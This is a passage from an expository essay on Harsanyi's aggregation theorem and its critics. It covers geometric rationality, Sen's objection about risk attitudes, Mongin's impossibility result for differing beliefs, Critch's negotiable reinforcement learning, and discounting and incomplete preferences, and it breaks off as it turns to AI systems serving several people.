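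The fuller descriptions also create some impossible lotteries, which a trustee who uses the theorem must still rank because it requires a ranking of all lotteries. For example, one lottery is certain to produce the outcome "Gail wins the ticket in a fair toss", but if Gail is certain to win, the toss isn't fair.

### After the coin has landed

Harsanyi can also tell when to stop tossing if the procedure is described. Once Gail has won fairly, the sum is 1.2, and another toss wouldn't raise it. If he applied W from scratch after each toss, he would always want to toss again, as the trustee did with A and C.

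Scott Garrabrant avoids this by judging whole plans in advance. He calls his approach geometric rationality, and *unpacking geometric rationality* restates it in simpler terms. For two parties, the rule is to maximise

EU1^a1 × EU2^a2

where EU1 and EU2 are the parties' expected utilities and the exponents a1 and a2 are positive and add up to 1. This is a weighted geometric mean. If the exponents are equal, it ranks options as W does. Like W, it can prefer a lottery to every outcome in it, so it gives up independence.

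Garrabrant's example is a married couple choosing where to spend the rest of their lives. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston, but there is an 80% chance that he will get an important job in California. These utilities fit the story:

| | Wife | Husband | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
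| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

If California were impossible, the couple would choose Boston over Atlanta. With an 80% chance of California, they prefer Atlanta as the fallback, because the husband already has a good chance of getting what he wants. This violates independence, since adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their ranking.

The couple therefore seem vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose they choose the plan with Atlanta, the job falls through, and somebody offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. If they compare the two cities afresh, they pay. Garrabrant replies that they don't want to switch, because they still take into account what would have happened if the job had come through, so they stay with the plan they thought fair at the start.

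One objection is that the husband would be happier in Boston in the only world that exists. Another is that the couple could agree in advance to move to Boston if the job fell through, with the husband compensating his wife. If the compensation she needed were small enough, both would be better off. Garrabrant assumes that it would be too large, which is reasonable for such a large decision.

The couple could also have used a weighted sum, with a weight of 4 for the wife and 1 for the husband. The totals are then 13 for Atlanta, 12 for Boston and 18 for California. They would go to California if they could and to Atlanta otherwise, and nobody could tempt them to change their minds. But they would also have chosen Atlanta if California had never been possible. Choosing Boston in that case requires a weight below 3 for the wife, while choosing Atlanta as the second choice requires a weight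 above 3. So giving up independence lets them adjust the implied weights to how well each of them is doing overall.

#### From weights to exponents

The two rules are closely related. Suppose a point on the Pareto frontier gives Ann an expected utility of p1 and Bob p2, both above zero, and maximises w1U1 + w2U2 with positive weights. The same point maximises the weighted product if each exponent is that party's share of the weighted sum:

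a1 = w1p1 / (w1p1 + w2p2)

a2 = w2p2 / (w1p1 + w2p2)

The proof uses the fact that a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean with the same weights. For any other available point (q1, q2),

(q1/p1)^a1 × (q2/p2)^a2 ≤ a1(q1/p1) + a2(q2/p2) = (w1q1 + w2q2) / (w1p1 + w2p2) ≤ 1

The last step holds because p has the highest weighted sum. So no available point has a larger product than p. The products can be equal only if q1/p1 equals q2/p2 and the weighted sums are also equal, which happens only when q is p.

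For B with w = 10, Ann contributes 60 to the sum and Bob 45, so their exponents are 4/7 and 3/7. B has the highest sum for any w between 9.17 and 11.25, so it has the highest product whenever Ann's exponent is between 0.55 and 0.6.

The product rule is most useful on the flat stretches of the frontier. For example, an even lottery between B and C gives Ann 3 and Bob 72.5. A trustee who wants this lottery can make it the only best choice by using the product rule with exponents of 0.275 and 0.725. No weight in a weighted sum would do that.

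As with any product rule, though, he still has to find n − 1 numbers and a meaningful zero for each party.

### Can a merger create a new value?

Richard Ngo objects that a weighted average doesn't let the parties add a shared value such as fairness. In his example, two agents each want as much cake as possible, and every extra cake is worth the same to them. A merged agent that maximises a weighted average gives everything to the side with the larger weight. With equal weights, the smallest incentive can make it favour one side completely. If the two agents toss a coin to decide who gets the larger weight, the winner gets permanent priority, and the loser has a strong reason to break the agreement.

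The agents may want their successor to value a fair division between them. But if neither agent valued fairness before the merger, unanimity prevents the successor from valuing it. For example, if both agents are indifferent between getting five cakes each and tossing a coin for all ten, the successor must be indifferent too.

A commenter on Ngo's argument replied that any merger off the Pareto frontier has an alternative that is better for everyone. Suppose the successor values equal division enough to prefer giving each agent 4.9 cakes to tossing a coin for all ten. Both original agents prefer the toss, which gives each an expected five cakes, so they would do better to build a successor that doesn't place this extra value on equal division. The only mergers they can't improve on in this way maximise a weighted sum, perhaps after a coin toss where the frontier is flat.

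In practice, equal weights may also produce a less arbitrary result than Ngo's example suggests. Suppose each day's flour can make ten cakes for one agent or six for the other, and each agent is equally likely to be the one who could get ten. Dividing the flour equally gives one agent five cakes and the other three, so each averages four a day. A merged agent with equal weights gives all the flour to whichever agent can get ten cakes from it, so each averages five. Both agents prefer this, although each day one of them gets no cake.

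Ngo responds that real parties can't choose just any merger. One spouse could avoid inconsistent decisions by making them all and giving full weight to the other's interests, but the other would have to trust the decision-maker to keep doing so. Two people who lack that trust may each keep some power, even though their separate decisions are sometimes wasteful. This is a good reason to avoid a full merger, but it doesn't show that a successor should value fairness for its own sake. Both parties would prefer a successor that wastes nothing if they could bind it, and if they can't, they need safeguards that a different formula won't provide.

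### The same feelings, different attitudes to risk

The objection about strength of feeling comes from Amartya Sen and John Weymark. Pivato (2010), in *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, illustrates it with two people, Juan and Sue, who get the same well-being from every outcome. Juan loves the thrill of gambling, but it gives Sue anxiety attacks, so their choices between lotteries lead to different utility functions.

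Suppose Juan and Sue would each have a well-being of 0 in the worst outcome, 0.5 in a middling outcome and 1 in the best. Juan's utility is the square of his well-being, and Sue's is the square root of hers. Juan then finds the middling outcome as good as a gamble with a 25% chance of the best outcome and a 75% chance of the worst. For Sue, the chance of the best outcome would have to be about 71%.

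| Change | Gain in well-being for either person | Gain in Juan's utility | Gain in Sue's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst to middling | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| middling to best | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

With equal weights, a trustee who can raise only one of Sue and Juan from worst to middling chooses Sue. If he can raise one of them from middling to best, he chooses Juan. Yet the gains in well-being are equal, and the trustee's options involve no risk. No other weights would make both steps count equally for the two of them. Multiplying Juan's utility by 2.8 would equalize the lower step, but the upper step would then count about seven times as much for Juan as for Sue.

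Sen and Weymark argue that Harsanyi hasn't defended utilitarianism. He shows that the merged function is a weighted sum of utilities derived from lotteries, but utilitarians want to maximise the sum of well-being. A person's utility and well-being put outcomes in the same order, but nothing in the theorem implies that the spacing is the same, so a sum of utilities may not be a sum of well-being. Greaves points out that this problem is separate from the missing comparison between people. It would remain even if everyone agreed on the weights.

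Weymark also argued that the shape of the formula has no significance. The trustee's function for Juan and Sue is a simple sum of their utilities. In terms of well-being, the same function is the square of Juan's well-being plus the square root of Sue's. Both formulas produce the same ranking, and decision theorists write preferences as expected utilities only for convenience. Sen concluded that Harsanyi had proved "primarily a representation theorem", a result about how to write a ranking down.

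Harsanyi objected that if Sen accepted that society should maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, then refusing to call them welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but that he may have had good reason to.

### Is there anything else to measure?

One reply is that attitudes to risk do affect the utilities, and should. Suppose the trustee must choose, for two people like Sue, between the middling outcome for both and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome for both and a 40% chance of the worst. Both people prefer the middling outcome, which has a utility of 0.71 for each, compared with 0.6 for the gamble. But the gamble has the higher expected total of well-being, 1.2 compared with 1. A trustee who maximises well-being would therefore make both take a risk that neither wants, which seems paternalistic.

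Pivato finds this reply incomplete because it doesn't show that adding the utilities is the right way to combine people's attitudes to risk, or why those attitudes should matter when a decision involves no risk. As an alternative, he imagines that Juan and Sue appoint delegates who want the same outcomes as they do but are neutral about risk. The sum of the delegates' utilities is then the sum of Juan's and Sue's well-being. But to find the delegates' utilities, the trustee needs to know how much well-being each outcome brings, and he can't learn that from Sue's own choices between lotteries.

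John Broome questions whether there is an amount of good separate from the one the lottery method gives. In a passage that Greaves quotes, he doubts that we have "a clear intuitive concept of good that is quantitative". We can often tell that one life is better for someone than another, but not how much better. If there is no separate amount, the lottery method defines how much better one life is than another, so it can't get that wrong.

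Greaves develops a similar defence. If someone asks whether a cube-shaped box that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide, the question has no answer until they decide whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Greaves argues that "well-being", as the early utilitarians used it, was probably unclear in the same way. Harsanyi could therefore choose a precise meaning that fits the old usage, then ask whether utilitarianism is true in that sense. Greaves's only complaint is that he should have said he was doing this.

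This defence is stronger if other measures of well-being are hard to find. Counting noticeable steps and measuring brain activity have the drawbacks described earlier. Greaves also considers adding up separate contributions from things like health and housing, but doubts that they are independent enough for this to work. Preferences between lotteries at least show how much a change matters to a person, because they show what risks she would take for it.

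But Juan and Sue seem easy to imagine, which counts against the defence. Part of the difference between them disappears if we describe the outcomes more fully, as with the fair toss. Sue's anxiety while she waits for a result is bad for her, so it belongs in the outcome. Suppose a pill removed the anxiety and she still insisted on a 71% chance. She might be cautious about gains she values as much as Juan does, or the step from worst to middling might matter more to her than the step from middling to best. Broome and Greaves can argue that these are two descriptions of the same facts. Sen would say they are different, and that Sue can tell by introspection which is true.

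### Granting Sen his measure

Mathias Risse divides utilitarianism into separate claims, including that only consequences matter, that beliefs about them are probabilities, and that we should judge states of affairs by people's well-being. Risse thinks the theorem can contribute to the debate even if no theorem could settle all of it. A person can accept some of these claims and still want an argument for adding up well-being.

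*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) offers such an argument without denying that well-being is a separate quantity. It starts with a traditional utilitarian, who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being and has no view about lotteries. It then assumes that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the expected utility axioms and Pareto indifference, and proves that well-being and lottery-based utility must have the same spacing.

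With Juan and Sue as described, such an extension is impossible. The utilitarian finds these three outcomes equally good, since each has a total well-being of 1:

| | Juan's well-being | Sue's well-being | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both middling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Juan best, Sue worst | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Juan worst, Sue best | 0 | 1 | 1 |

By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking would have to follow a weighted sum of Juan's and Sue's utilities. The last two outcomes are equally good only if the weights are equal, but equal weights make the first outcome worse than the others.

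The general argument starts by taking a little well-being from Sue and giving Juan the same amount. The total hasn't changed, so the extended ranking must rank the two outcomes as equally good. Juan's weighted utility must therefore rise by as much as Sue's falls. This is true whatever Juan's initial level of well-being, so equal steps in his well-being always produce equal steps in his utility. The full proof assumes that well-being varies continuously and that people's interests differ enough for such transfers to be possible. Given these assumptions, anyone who satisfies Harsanyi's premises maximises a weighted sum of well-being, though the weights may be unequal.

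Greaves objects that this proof needs a measure of well-being that is independent of lotteries, and doubts that the word "well-being" picks one out. Without such a measure, the well-being functions in the proof are uninterpreted mathematics, and Sen's objection doesn't refer to anything definite either. If there is such a measure, Fleurbaey and Mongin's argument applies, and an opponent who is sure that Juan and Sue could exist has to deny that the utilitarian ranking extends to lotteries in the required way. As Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge, the most serious way to deny this is to reject either the axioms for society, as Diamond did, or unanimity about risky options. If unanimity is rejected, a trustee who maximises the well-being of the two people like Sue can impose a gamble that both would refuse.

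### If the aim is only to merge preferences

A trustee who wants to act on people's preferences can accept most of what Sen and Weymark say. The theorem's premises concern preferences between lotteries, and its conclusion holds whether or not the utilities measure well-being. If Ann is cautious, her caution is part of the preferences the trustee has agreed to respect. If the parties are rival objectives rather than people, there may be no well-being for the weighted sum to leave out.

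The trustee has to be careful about how he interprets the weights. Scaling Juan's and Sue's utilities from 0 to 1 favours Sue when someone needs rescuing from the worst outcome, and Juan when someone can have the best one. He can't defend either preference by saying that the person he favours feels more strongly.

For Ann and Bob, the difference could change the decision. Ann's choices place B 60% of the way from C to A, so with w = 10, B has the highest sum, at 105. Suppose that part of the 60% reflects Ann's caution and that B's benefit to her is only halfway between C's and A's, while Bob's numbers measure his well-being accurately. If the range from C to A still counts the same, B's total falls to 95, below the totals of 100 for A and C. A trustee who maximises well-being would then choose A or C, while one who merges preferences would still choose B.

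## What if the parties disagree about probabilities, discount time differently or have incomplete preferences?

So far Ann, Bob and the trustee have agreed on every probability. Now suppose Ann thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, while Bob thinks the chance is 30%. The trustee can choose either B for certain or a plan that leads to A if it rains and C if it stays dry.

| Plan | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
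|---|---|---|
| B for certain | 6 | 45 |
| A if it rains, C if it stays dry | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 |

Ann and Bob both prefer the second plan, which is in effect a bet on the weather. But a trustee with w = 10 prefers B whatever he thinks about the weather, because B's weighted sum is 105, while A's and C's are both 100. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes everyone uses the same probabilities.

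### Mongin's impossibility result

In 1995 Philippe Mongin proved that the conflict is general. In his setting, each party has a utility function and probabilities, and ranks plans by expected utility. The trustee must also rank plans by expected utility, and must respect unanimity. As Brandl summarises the result in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), the trustee's preferences must be identical to one party's unless all the parties have the same probabilities or the same utility function.

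Ann and Bob show how this happens. Suppose everyone agrees about the chances in a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. Harsanyi's theorem applies to plans that depend only on the draw, so the trustee's utility function is a weighted sum. Now compare two plans:

- A if it rains, otherwise D
- A if the ticket's number is 90 or lower, otherwise D

Ann is indifferent because she thinks each plan has a 90% chance of leading to A. Bob is indifferent because A and D are both worth 0 to him. By Pareto indifference, the trustee must be indifferent too. So if he gives Ann any weight, he must think the chance of rain is 90%.

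We can make the same comparison with B in place of A and 30 in place of 90. This time Ann is indifferent because B and D are equally good for her, and Bob is indifferent because he thinks both plans have a 30% chance of leading to B. So a trustee who gives Bob any weight must think the chance of rain is 30%. The trustee can't think the chance is both 90% and 30%, so he must ignore either Ann or Bob and take both his probabilities and his utilities from the other.

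### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Mongin doubted that unanimity should always count when beliefs differ. Two people with different beliefs and different aims can prefer the same plan because the two differences cancel out, and he called this "spurious unanimity".

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two men who agree to fight a duel. For each of them, winning has a utility of 1, not fighting has 0 and losing, which is fatal, has −5. Each man therefore prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Both want to fight because each is at least 85% sure that he will win, although they can't both be right. A trustee who gave the men equal weight would prefer no duel, whoever he thought would win, because their utilities add up to −4 either way.

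Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* applies the same idea to people who agree to go to war when both sides are confident.

Their solution is to count unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes, as with the ticket draw. If all the parties are indifferent between two plans of this kind, the trustee must be indifferent too. Gilboa and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when two things are true:

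- The trustee's utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, plus a constant.
- His probability for any event is a weighted sum of the parties' probabilities for it, with weights that add up to 1.

The first part is Harsanyi's theorem again. For the second, suppose everyone thinks an event has a chance of one half. Then everyone is indifferent between getting x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and getting y if it happens and x if it doesn't. The trustee must be indifferent too, so he must also think the chance is one half. The rest of the proof extends this to other events, assuming events can be split into parts as small as we like. As with Pareto indifference earlier, ruling out negative weights requires stronger conditions.

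The trustee now has two lists of weights, one for utilities and one for probabilities, so with n parties he has 2(n − 1) free ratios to set instead of n − 1. The lists can differ for good reason, since Ann might know more about the weather than Bob even if her interests matter no more than his.

### Averaging the beliefs

Brandl proposes a rule that sets both lists of weights. It gives everyone's probabilities equal weight, scales each utility function to run from 0 to 1, and adds up the results. For Ann and Bob, this gives a 60% chance of rain and w = 10, so the trustee chooses B over the bet.

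Six axioms lead to this rule when there are at least three people and four outcomes. For the new axiom, suppose the merged ranking finds two plans equally good, and someone who was indifferent between all plans comes to prefer the first. If her probabilities for the outcomes of both plans match those used in the merged ranking, that ranking must now put the first plan higher. The requirement about probabilities excludes cases like the duel, where a new supporter's reasons may contradict everyone else's.

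Another axiom extends a condition that Dhillon and Mertens used to derive relative utilitarianism. If everyone finds a plan exactly as good as some other plan on a list, the ranking of the plans on the list can't depend on which of them that plan matches. The remaining four axioms are milder: the merged ranking must be indifferent if everyone is, no one person may dictate its probabilities, small changes in preferences must not change it abruptly, and it must treat people alike. The rule uses the 0-to-1 scale, so the earlier objections to that scale apply too.

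Averaging the parties' probabilities can ignore what they know between them. Suppose a parcel is in the hall, the kitchen or the study. Ann has searched the study and Bob has searched the hall, and neither found it. Each thinks the other two rooms are equally likely, so both give the kitchen a 50% chance. They can choose an offer that pays them £100 each if the parcel isn't in the kitchen, or one that pays them £90 each if it is. Both prefer the first offer, and so does a trustee who averages their probabilities. But their two searches together show that the parcel is in the kitchen, so the first offer will pay nothing.

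Pivato and Tchouante (2024) raise this objection to Gilboa and colleagues' condition in *Bayesian social aggregation*. They add that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition also knows enough to pool their information, because the beliefs show which possibilities each person has ruled out.

A trustee who averages also overrules people on matters that concern only them. Suppose the trustee can let Ann have A instead of D on one of two conditions, that it rains or that a ticket's number is 70 or lower. Ann prefers the rain condition and Bob doesn't care, but a trustee who thinks the chance of rain is 60% chooses the ticket. Ann and Bob's agreement isn't spurious, since only Ann has a preference.

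*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a different test, in which unanimity counts if some single set of beliefs could justify everyone's preference. The paper points out that tastes can't be wrong, but when people trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them must be mistaken. Ann's choice of rain over the ticket passes, because a shared belief in a 90% chance of rain would justify it. The bet between A and C fails, because Ann would want it only if the chance of rain was above 60%, and Bob only if it was below 55%.

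This test seems to separate the good cases from the bad ones better, but it doesn't give the trustee a merged function. Suppose Ann would rather bet on rain than on drawing a ticket numbered 80 or lower when winning gets her A instead of D. Bob would rather bet on drawing a ticket numbered 40 or lower than on rain when winning gets him B instead of D. Both preferences pass the test, and in each case the other person is indifferent. To respect both, a trustee who gives Ann and Bob positive weights would have to believe that the chance of rain is above 80% and below 40%. So he can use the test to reject bad agreements, but no single set of probabilities lets him respect every agreement that passes.

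The result of averaging also generally depends on whether the trustee averages before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose he takes an equal average of Ann's and Bob's beliefs today, and it rains tomorrow. If he updates that average by the usual rules of probability, Ann's beliefs about everything else get three times the weight of Bob's, because she gave rain a 90% chance and he gave it 30%. If he instead waits for each of them to update and then takes an equal average, their beliefs get the same weight.

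### Letting the weights change

The alternative is to respect every unanimous preference, including a preference for a bet. The trustee then has to change the weights on Ann's and Bob's utilities as well as on their beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out how to do this for a machine that two parties build to act for both.

The argument starts with the Pareto frontier. Each party now judges a policy by its own probabilities, but the set of attainable points is still convex if the machine can randomise. So any policy that isn't wasteful maximises

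w1E1[U1] + w2E2[U2]

where E1 is an expected value calculated with the first party's probabilities, and E2 uses the second party's. Each of these expected utilities is a sum over the things the machine might observe. Every observation contributes its probability times the expected utility if the machine observes it. We can therefore collect the terms for each observation o separately. Once the machine has observed o, it should choose the action that maximises

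w1P1(o) × E1[U1 given o] + w2P2(o) × E2[U2 given o]

Here P1(o) and P2(o) are the probabilities that the two parties gave to o in advance. The machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what happened. After a series of observations, it uses the probability that the party gave to the whole series, given the machine's actions. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, which Critch wrote with Nishant Desai and Stuart Russell, gives a shorter proof of the same result.

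On the 0-to-1 scale, w = 10 means Ann and Bob start with equal weights. If it rains, the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's becomes 0.9 to 0.3, or 3 to 1. If it stays dry, the ratio becomes 0.1 to 0.7, or 1 to 7.

| Weather | Ann's weight to Bob's, on the 0-to-1 scale | w | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 3 to 1 | 30 | A |
| dry | 1 to 7 | 1.43 | C |

The machine therefore carries out the bet that Ann and Bob both wanted. If they made the same forecasts for a second day and it rained again, the ratio would rise to 9 to 1. If they had the same beliefs, both weights would always change by the same factor and the ratio would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

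Both parties can expect to gain from a disagreement about something neither of them cares about. In Critch's example, two people own a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to each of them and half a cake is worth 20. One is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show the cake with a red tint, and the other is 90% sure of a green tint. If the robot gives the whole cake to the first owner when it looks red and to the second when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from sharing it.

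No fixed weights can produce this policy. If the first owner has between a third and two-thirds of the total weight, the robot always halves the cake. With less than a third, it gives the second owner everything whatever the colour, and with more than two-thirds it gives the first owner everything. At exactly a third or two-thirds, two of these options tie, and one of the owners expects at most 20 however the robot breaks the tie.

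Critch compares the machine to someone who thinks one of the two parties has both true beliefs and the right goals, but doesn't know which one. For this person, any evidence about the facts is also evidence about the goals. Many philosophers would call this a mistake, since Ann's success in predicting rain is no evidence that her interests matter more. But Critch suggests that a person who decided this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

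### Would they still agree afterwards?

Suppose it rains and the machine chooses A. Ann gets 10 and Bob gets nothing, although he would have got 45 from B. Bob can complain that Ann's interests count three times as much as before only because she predicted the weather correctly. The machine's defenders can answer that he wanted this policy and lost a fair bet. Both are right, so the force of Bob's complaint depends on how much an earlier agreement should bind people, when that agreement existed only because each thought the other was wrong about the weather.

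*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* uses a simulation to test how the losing party would view the machine's actions as they happen. The machine moves across a grid with two goals. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that its moves always work. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 20% chance of sending it the wrong way.

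In a world where moves always work, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the first party's relative weight by 1/0.8, or 1.25. After eight successes in a row, that weight was about six times its starting value, and the agent turned towards goal 1. Until then, the second party would still have expected a good result, but its expectations then fell sharply. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party had given this a probability of zero, so its weight dropped to zero and could never recover. The paper warns that parties who foresee this may be tempted to end their cooperation.

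The theory also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch admits that this is unrealistic if Bob has seen something that Ann hasn't. Ann should want to learn what he knows before she bets against him, and might give up some of her weight for that information. Critch also notes that parties may have reasons to misreport their beliefs, as they do with their utilities.

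Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, objects that the bet can be bad for everyone if the machine is better informed than the parties. Suppose the trustee has a reliable forecast that gives a 58% chance of rain. The bet is then worth 5.8 to Ann and 42 to Bob, and B is better for both. If the trustee shares the forecast and they believe it, they will no longer want to bet. If they don't believe it, the trustee has to choose between the plan they both want and the plan he thinks is better for both.

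A trustee with authority over Ann and Bob might reasonably choose B. Critch instead considered parties who will build separate machines unless they agree on a joint one. They will use their own beliefs to compare the joint machine with the alternatives, so they will find it less attractive if it refuses bets they want. The case for changing the weights is therefore strongest when the parties' consent is essential and nobody can correct them.

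### Parties who discount the future differently

Many people care more about what happens soon than about what happens later, and a discount factor measures how much more. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, something good next year is worth 90% as much as the same thing now, and in two years it is worth 81% as much.

People with different discount factors can trade just as people with different beliefs can. Suppose the trustee divides one cake this year and another next year between an impatient person with a discount factor of 0.5 and a patient one with a discount factor of 0.9. Each person's enjoyment is proportional to the amount of cake they get.

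| Division | Impatient person | Patient person |
|---|---|---|
| half each, both years | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 |
| 90% to the impatient person this year, all to the patient person next year | 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 |

Both prefer the second division. This agreement isn't spurious, because neither of them has to be wrong about anything.

But such trades change the weights over time. If the trustee starts with equal weights, a unit of utility next year has a present value of 0.9 to the patient person and 0.5 to the impatient one. To carry out his present plan, he has to use those numbers as weights next year, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. Each further year multiplies the ratio by 1.8, so after five years it is about 19 to 1.

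This causes trouble for reinforcement learning, where developers usually describe a goal by a reward for each step and one discount factor. The reward normally depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened before. Pitis proves that no reward of this kind can represent the merged preferences if all of the following hold:

- The merged preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms and Pareto indifference.
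- What the agent now prefers for tomorrow is what it will prefer tomorrow.
- Every objective has some influence, and their discount factors may differ.

The merged value has to discount each objective at its own rate, but a single discount factor applies the same rate to all of them. A single factor therefore works only if the rates are equal.

In Pitis's example, an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent gives the two objectives equal weight and adds their values:

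| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| always play | 1.00 |
| always work | 3.00 |
| play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But at the next step the agent faces the same four plans with the same values, so if it still uses equal weights, it plays again. It puts off work forever and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

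The agent can avoid this by remembering the changed weights. After one step, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. It only has to store one extra number for each objective. The theorem determines the ratio of the weights but not the merged function's overall discount rate, which Pitis considers a further ethical question.

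Remembering the weights makes the agent consistent, but the first step's preferences then determine everything that follows. By the twentieth step, work has about 70,000 times the weight of play, even though an agent starting afresh at that step would enjoy play as much as ever. If the steps are generations of people, the later generations have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. Treating all steps alike can also rule out a better plan. The best plan that does the same thing at every step is to work all the time, but playing once at the start and then working is better for the first step and no worse for the later ones.

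Pitis suggests two compromises. The agent could reset its weights after a fixed number of steps, in which case it would play once and work until each reset. Or it could mix the inherited weights with fresh ones at every step, so that old preferences gradually lose their influence. In a version of the example where the agent slowly comes to want to play only once every ten steps, the results depend on the share given to the inherited weights:

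| Share of inherited weights | Best plan | Value for the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 1 | play once, then always work | 3.200 |

With a share of 0.9, the first step gets 97% of the value it could have had, and the agent still adapts to its new preferences. But the share is another free parameter that someone has to choose.

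### Parties who can't compare some options

Completeness, the axiom that a person can compare any two lotteries, is also open to doubt. Suppose Ann is sure that B is better than a 50% chance of A with C otherwise, and worse than a 70% chance, but can't compare it with any chance in between. She still finds D exactly as good as B. We can describe her preferences with a set of utility functions, one for each value of B from 5 to 7, that all agree on A and C. She prefers one lottery to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher.

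*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends the theorem to such sets and allows the trustee to have a set of functions too. If he respects the parties' unanimous weak preferences (Pareto weak preference), each function in his set is a weighted sum of one function from each party's set, with no negative weights. The result needs a technical condition, which can always be met if, for example, each party's preferences come from finitely many utility functions. If he respects only unanimous indifference (Pareto indifference), a merged function may add one of Ann's functions and subtract another.

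With w = 10 and all of Ann's functions, B's total ranges from 95 to 115, so the trustee can't rank B against A or C, which both have 100. But the theorem also allows him to keep only the function that gives B a value of 6, and then he chooses B. He can therefore be more decisive than Ann. Danan and colleagues point out that the weights are even less unique than before, because the same merged function can come from different choices of functions from the parties' sets.

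The trustee can also be less decisive than the parties, which helps if he can't settle on a weight. Suppose Ann's original function describes her exactly, but the trustee knows only that w should be between 9.5 and 11. B has the highest sum throughout that range, so he can choose it without a precise weight. If his range is 8 to 12, he can still reject D, but he can't rank A, B and C. The theorem doesn't determine how he should choose among them.

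In January 2026, Kurata and Nakamura argued in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* that ordinary unanimity overlooks a kind of agreement. Suppose Ann is undecided between B and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. Bob prefers B, which gives him a utility of 45, while the lottery gives him an expected utility of 40. Ordinary unanimity doesn't apply because Ann doesn't prefer B. But Ann and Bob agree in one respect, which is that neither of them thinks the lottery is at least as good as B.

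A trustee who follows Danan and colleagues' theorem can ignore this. He can keep only the function that gives B a value of 5 for Ann, use w = 10, and rank the lottery above B by 100 to 95. Kurata and Nakamura rule this out with a new condition. If no party thinks one lottery is at least as good as another, the merged preferences can't rank it at least as good either.

They prove that, if there is some pair of outcomes that every function of every party ranks the same way, this condition is equivalent to a second requirement on the trustee's set. However we pick one function from each party's set, the trustee's set must contain a weighted sum of the functions we picked, with no negative weights and at least one positive. The earlier theorem requires all the trustee's functions to come from the parties but lets him leave out as many combinations as he likes, whereas the new one requires him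 to include at least one for each selection. If all the parties have the same set of functions, the two conditions together require the trustee to have that set too, up to changes of scale, so he can't rank two outcomes that all the parties leave unranked.

Some preferences also violate continuity. In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) describe someone who can only roughly compare fame with love, and who cares about money only when two options offer the same fame and love. Representing how good an option is for her takes a list of numbers and a rule for comparing lists, rather than a single number. McCarthy and colleagues prove that even then, and even with infinitely many parties, a merged ranking that satisfies Pareto indifference is given by a linear combination of the parties' lists.

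One of their further conditions gives undecided parties a veto. If one party can't compare two options and all the others think the first is at least as good, the merged ranking can't put the first at least as high as the second. In the example, Ann's indecision prevents the trustee from ranking B above the lottery, while Kurata and Nakamura's condition prevents him from ranking the lottery above B. A trustee who accepts both conditions has to remain undecided, even if a thousand people like Bob prefer B. That seems to give one person's indecision too much influence. A trustee who has to act can reject the veto, keep Kurata and Nakamura's condition and choose B.

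## What follows for AI systems that serve several people or objectives?

An AI system that acts for many people, or that has to meet several of its developers' objectives, is in the trustee's position. Writers on AI safety first applied Harsanyi's theorem to hypothetical, very powerful systems. Developers of today's language models have the same problem when they add up several rewards, pool the judgements of many people or average the values people report. Each of these methods gives weights to the people or objectives involved, even if nobody chose the weights.

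### An AI that acts for humanity

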